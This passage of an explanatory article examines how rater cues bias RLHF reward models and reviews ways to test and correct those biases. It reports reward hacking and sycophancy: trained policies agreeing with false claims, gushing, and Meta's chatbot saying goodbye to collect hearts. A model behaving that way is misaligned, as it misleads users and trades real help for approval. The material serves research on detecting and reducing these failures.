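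| The reward model favours the feature more than people do | None for natural answers | Human votes on rewritten answers, especially for jargon and vagueness (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Optimisation makes the feature more common | Meta's heart experiment, including the rise in "bye" | Lists and bold text (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues); agreement with planted mistakes (Shapira and colleagues) |

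Of the experiments discussed here, only Meta's covers the full path from real users' reactions to the effect on a chatbot's answers. For hesitation and strained raters, only calculations support the later steps.

The separate results can't simply be joined into one chain, because they concern different features. Reward models exaggerated people's taste for jargon but not for sycophancy, and a planted preference for lists is weak evidence of how strongly a reward model would learn warmth from raters who were only being polite.

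## Tests that isolate a cue and measures that limit it

A single experiment could follow one cue from the rating screen to the finished model. Much like Pfungst's tests with Hans, it would change one thing and keep the rest the same.

### A randomised test

Suppose a developer suspects that the question "Which answer do you like more?" biases raters towards warm answers. She could test this in four steps.

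1. For each rater, the software picks at random between that question and "Which answer would help the user more?" The answers, their order and the pay stay the same.
2. The developer trains one reward model on the labels from each group, or arm, using the same starting model and settings.
3. She optimises one policy against each reward model, with the same λ.
4. Both policies answer prompts that played no part in training. People who don't know which policy wrote which answer then count the warm ones.

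If the policies differ by more than chance, the question on the screen caused the difference. If they don't, the earlier steps show where the effect disappeared. For example, the labels might differ between the arms while the reward models score warm answers alike.

The number of labels needed in each arm depends on the size of the shift:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

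Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the warm answer in the two arms. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the 5% significance level. For a shift from 0.50 to 0.53, n is about 4,350 per arm, or 8,700 comparisons in total. A one-percentage-point shift would need about 39,000 per arm, and a ten-point shift about 385.

The formula assumes independent comparisons. If the developer assigns whole teams to one question or the other, she needs many more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a correlation of 0.1 as an illustration. At that correlation, with teams of 200 and one label per rater, the design effect is 20.9, so she needs about 91,000 labels per arm (455 teams) instead of 4,350. Even a correlation of 0.014 would require about 16,500 labels from 82 teams. Randomising raters within each team avoids most of this increase, because a team's habits then affect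 both arms equally. She still can't treat several labels from the same rater as independent, because they are also correlated.

Detecting a shift is easier than predicting what it will do to a model. With 4,350 labels per arm, the 95% confidence interval around a 3-point shift runs from about 1 to 5 points. If a model writes warm answers 30% of the time before training, and λ is 0.1, that range corresponds to anything from under 40% to over 75% warm answers after training. Training results also vary randomly, so the developer would need several runs per arm. Two arms with identical screens would show how much policies can differ by chance.

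To isolate the effect of hearts given to farewells, a company could remove the heart button from closing messages for a random half of users and train on each half's reactions separately. Of the experiments discussed here, the one in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* comes closest to this design, but it varied the weight on hearts in training rather than the interface.

Developers can't assign hesitation at random, but they can vary how they use it by training on the same labels with and without response-time weights, which requires no new raters. To study strain, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions. This would need ethical review because the material could retraumatise people. A gentler version would give a random group of raters fewer distressing prompts than usual.

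### Clues in existing data

Developers can also look for signs of a cue in labels they already have. If the software placed answers at random, the left-hand answer should win half the time. A higher share shows that position affects choices. Showing the same pair in both orders tests the effect of position more directly, since any difference in quality stays the same. But neither check can detect a cue tied to an answer's content, because a rater drawn to warmth will choose the warm answer on either side.

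Repeated items show how noisy the labels are. If a rater judges the same pair twice and changes her mind, at least one of her labels was a poor guide to a lasting preference. Consistent choices are harder to interpret, because the wording of the question could be leading her to pick the warm answer every time. Repeating the pair with different wording would be more informative, provided that the software randomises which wording comes first.

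Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing their hypothesis about strain by checking whether raters' choices drift within a session, as it predicts. Raters with the same employer might also shift together when a policy changes. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after controlling for the topic, the model that wrote the answers and changes in the instructions. Public datasets often include timestamps, but rater identifiers are less reliable.

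Drift alone doesn't show what caused it. A rater may choose differently after two hours because she is tired or because she has become better at the job. Shuffling the prompts within each session would at least rule out a change in the material as the cause. A cue that is present throughout the session, such as the question on the screen, may cause no drift at all.

Developers most often check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts labels held out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check can't expose a bias if the same group of raters supplied both the training labels and the held-out ones. A model that has learned the raters' bias will even predict their choices better.

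### Measuring what a reward model rewards

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, developed a measure called *feature imprint*, the number of points that a feature adds to an answer's score when the other listed features stay the same. They estimate it with a regression:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (imprint × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. "Target features" are the qualities that developers want the reward model to learn, here helpfulness and harmlessness. "Spoiler features" are those it may learn by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone.

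Revel and colleagues applied this to 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, with GPT-4 Turbo marking 19 features in each text. They compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Both had trained on other datasets, but only the second had also trained on Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, and the imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, 2.09 would give a harmless answer an 89% chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one, and 0.81 would give an eloquent answer a 69% chance of beating a plain one. Training on Anthropic's data therefore reduced the reward for eloquence but did not remove it.

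In another test, a separate language model reworded 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning roughly the same, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%.

An imprint can't show why a reward model favours a feature. Eloquent answers may also be clearer or better argued, and the regression will attribute the effect of those qualities to eloquence if they are missing from the list. The features are also uncertain, since Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model supplied them.

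Even a correct imprint describes only the answers, so a high score for positive tone could come from raters' politeness, the question on the screen or a settled preference for cheerful answers. The measure would be more useful as part of the randomised test. If positive tone had an imprint of 0.8 in one arm and 0.5 in the other, the difference of 0.3 would estimate how much the interface contributed, subject to the randomness of training.

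### Collecting labels differently

Hiding which model wrote an answer prevents raters from favouring a model by name. The general case for blinding is strong, and little is lost because raters seldom need the name. But the answer's style is still visible. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models could pick up each chatbot's style from its answers, and an experienced rater may be able to do the same.

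Independent raters should help if the author-coupling conjecture is right. According to Shapira and colleagues, a rater might favour agreement because she shares the user's mistaken belief or because she finds agreement kinder. An independent rater is less likely to share the belief, unless the mistake is common, but she may still prefer the kinder answer. A developer who uses independent raters also loses information that only the user has, such as whether the suggested code ran.

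A "no preference" button lets raters without an opinion avoid a forced choice. In the earlier example, the 40% of raters without an opinion all chose the warm answer, A, and the fitted gap was about 1.64. If they had all used the button instead, the gap would be 1 if the developer dropped their judgements, or about 0.57 if she split each one evenly between the two answers.

The right figure depends on whether the developer wants the view of people with an opinion or of the whole group. Dropping the undecided raters also discards 40% of the labels she paid for. The button works only if undecided raters press it. If half of them still chose A, dropping the rest would leave a gap of about 1.37. Some raters might also press it to avoid a difficult comparison, which would remove real preferences.

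None of the studies discussed here compares reward models trained with and without these three measures, so their results don't show how the measures affect a finished chatbot.

### Correcting the reward model

Counterfactual pairs can be used to train a reward model not to favor an answer for a surface feature. For jargon, for example, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer contained it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over this new version. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

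On average across five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement came mainly from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

The results were less encouraging for the other features. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models already chose lists about as often as people did and chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, so further training against these features moved the models away from people's choices. A developer therefore has to measure how much people prefer a feature before training a model against it.

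Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, test for length bias before correcting it. They take a pair in which the reward model prefers the longer answer, write several versions with the same content but a different length, and score the pair again. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length. They then shorten the longer answer to match the length of the other and train the reward model to prefer the originally shorter answer. They also train it to prefer an answer over a version of equal length with worse content.

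Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias and that a policy trained with the corrected reward model wrote more concise answers. However, the new label comes from the reward model's changed preference, and no person confirms that the other answer is better. If shortening an answer removes a useful detail, the preference may reverse because of the lost detail, not the length. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to filter out rewrites that change the meaning, so the result depends on how well the classifier works.

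Both methods correct a preference whether it came from a cue or from an accident of the data, so the developer doesn't need to know the cause. She must still name the feature in advance, pay for the rewrites and decide that the feature deserves no reward. Warmth is harder to treat this way than jargon, because a grieving user may be right to want it.

Distributional reward models are meant to identify answers that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict each answer's average score and its variance, which is large when raters are likely to differ. The model learns from all the raters' judgements on a pair of answers. A score difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

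They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than one on which raters agreed. On MultiPref, a standard model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and the distributional model scored 0.615, a gain of 0.16. Both predicted raters' choices with about 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the gain was 0.10. A different design that predicted the full spread of scores from 1 to 5 did better on that dataset, at 0.648, but was about two points less accurate than the standard model.

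An AUROC of 0.615 means a wrong ranking almost four times in ten. Training also requires several judgements per pair, though the finished model can estimate disagreement on pairs that nobody has rated. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive examples from a policy's training or handling them separately, but they didn't train a policy to test this. Like other checks based on disagreement, this one would probably miss a cue that influences raters in the same way.

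### Limiting what optimisation can exploit

Meta limited the influence of hearts by adjusting their weight, but even the smaller weight lowered the helpfulness score. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests that future work could instead reward an answer's likelihood of getting a heart only when the answer also scores highly for helpfulness.

The constraint would close a gap in Meta's training, which used separate sets of prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety. When the system selected replies for hearts, no helpfulness score could rule out a goodbye. Suppose a user says hello and the chatbot drafts four replies, with helpfulness scores of 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.4. The last is a cheerful goodbye with the highest heart score. With a minimum helpfulness of 1.3, the system would reject the goodbye and choose the reply with the highest heart score among the other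 three. If the user were leaving, the goodbye could meet the minimum.

The developer would have to run the helpfulness model on more prompts and choose the minimum score. If she set it too low, goodbyes would still pass, and if she set it too high, hearts would have almost no influence. The constraint also works only if the helpfulness model gives bad replies low scores. If annotators favour warm answers too, flattery could score well on both measures.

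Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement. They ask for the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model agree with false claims more often than it did at the start. For a given prompt, the amount to subtract from the score of every agreeing answer is

penalty = max(0, λ × ln(M₁ / M₀))

M₁ is the average of exp(score / λ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. By the earlier covariance condition, agreement grows only if M₁ is larger than M₀. The penalty lowers M₁ until it equals M₀. If M₁ is already smaller, training makes agreement less common, and the penalty is zero. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

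In the earlier example with a few gushing replies, corrections scored 1, mild agreement 0.5 and gushing 1.5. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.16.

| | Corrections | Mild agreement | Gushing | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Trained without the penalty | 32% | 0.1% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Trained with the penalty | 70% | under 0.1% | 30% | 0.70 |

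Agreement stays at 30%, as intended, but nearly all the agreeing answers are now gushing. The penalty treats all agreeing answers alike, so the optimiser still selects the highest-scoring ones. The resulting model is much better than one trained without the penalty, but worse than the starting model.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. It keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

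Both versions need a way to recognise false claims and a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can endorse a claim by omission, and a policy under strong optimisation may find forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That result supports the general approach but doesn't show whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the model's other qualities than a cruder one would.

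### Do AI raters avoid the problem?

Unlike human raters, an AI judge doesn't get tired or give positive feedback to be polite. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from written rules or other models, which could avoid annotators' biases. But they didn't compare AI feedback with human feedback, and the available evidence suggests that AI judges have their own biases.

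The clearest evidence concerns sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, favoured sycophantic answers far more often than people did. These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. All three are older models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

AI judges can also be consistent where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of answers on which raters disagreed, where one answer complied with a request and the other refused. The judge chose the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both answers were refusals, it usually favoured those that recommended professional help. This preference is roughly the opposite of the preference for comfort that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect from strained raters, so replacing people with an AI judge could replace one bias with another.

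A model used as a judge may also pass on a bias that it learned from people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that if GPT-4o has an unusually validating style, a model trained on its ratings could acquire that style without any ratings from the original raters. Their pilot study of Tülu 3 could detect such a change, but it couldn't show where GPT-4o's style came from.

Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice in 86% of the pairs where OpenAssistant's reward model matched that choice both before and after training on Anthropic's data, and in 34% of the pairs where the reward model went against it both times. Revel and colleagues think the two models may share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. Some human labels are mistakes, so the models could be right, but their agreement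 can't show that they are if they share a bias.

AI judges are at least much easier to test. By Lambert's figures, the 8,700 comparisons in the randomised test would cost $8,700 or more with human raters and under $87 with an AI judge. The developer could also show the judge each pair under both questions and in both orders, without its earlier choice affecting the next. But 8,700 labels from one judge would show only how that judge chooses. To learn whether AI feedback would reduce a cue's effect, she would need to train one policy on the judge's labels and another on people's labels for the same pairs, then compare both with answers that independent experts have checked.
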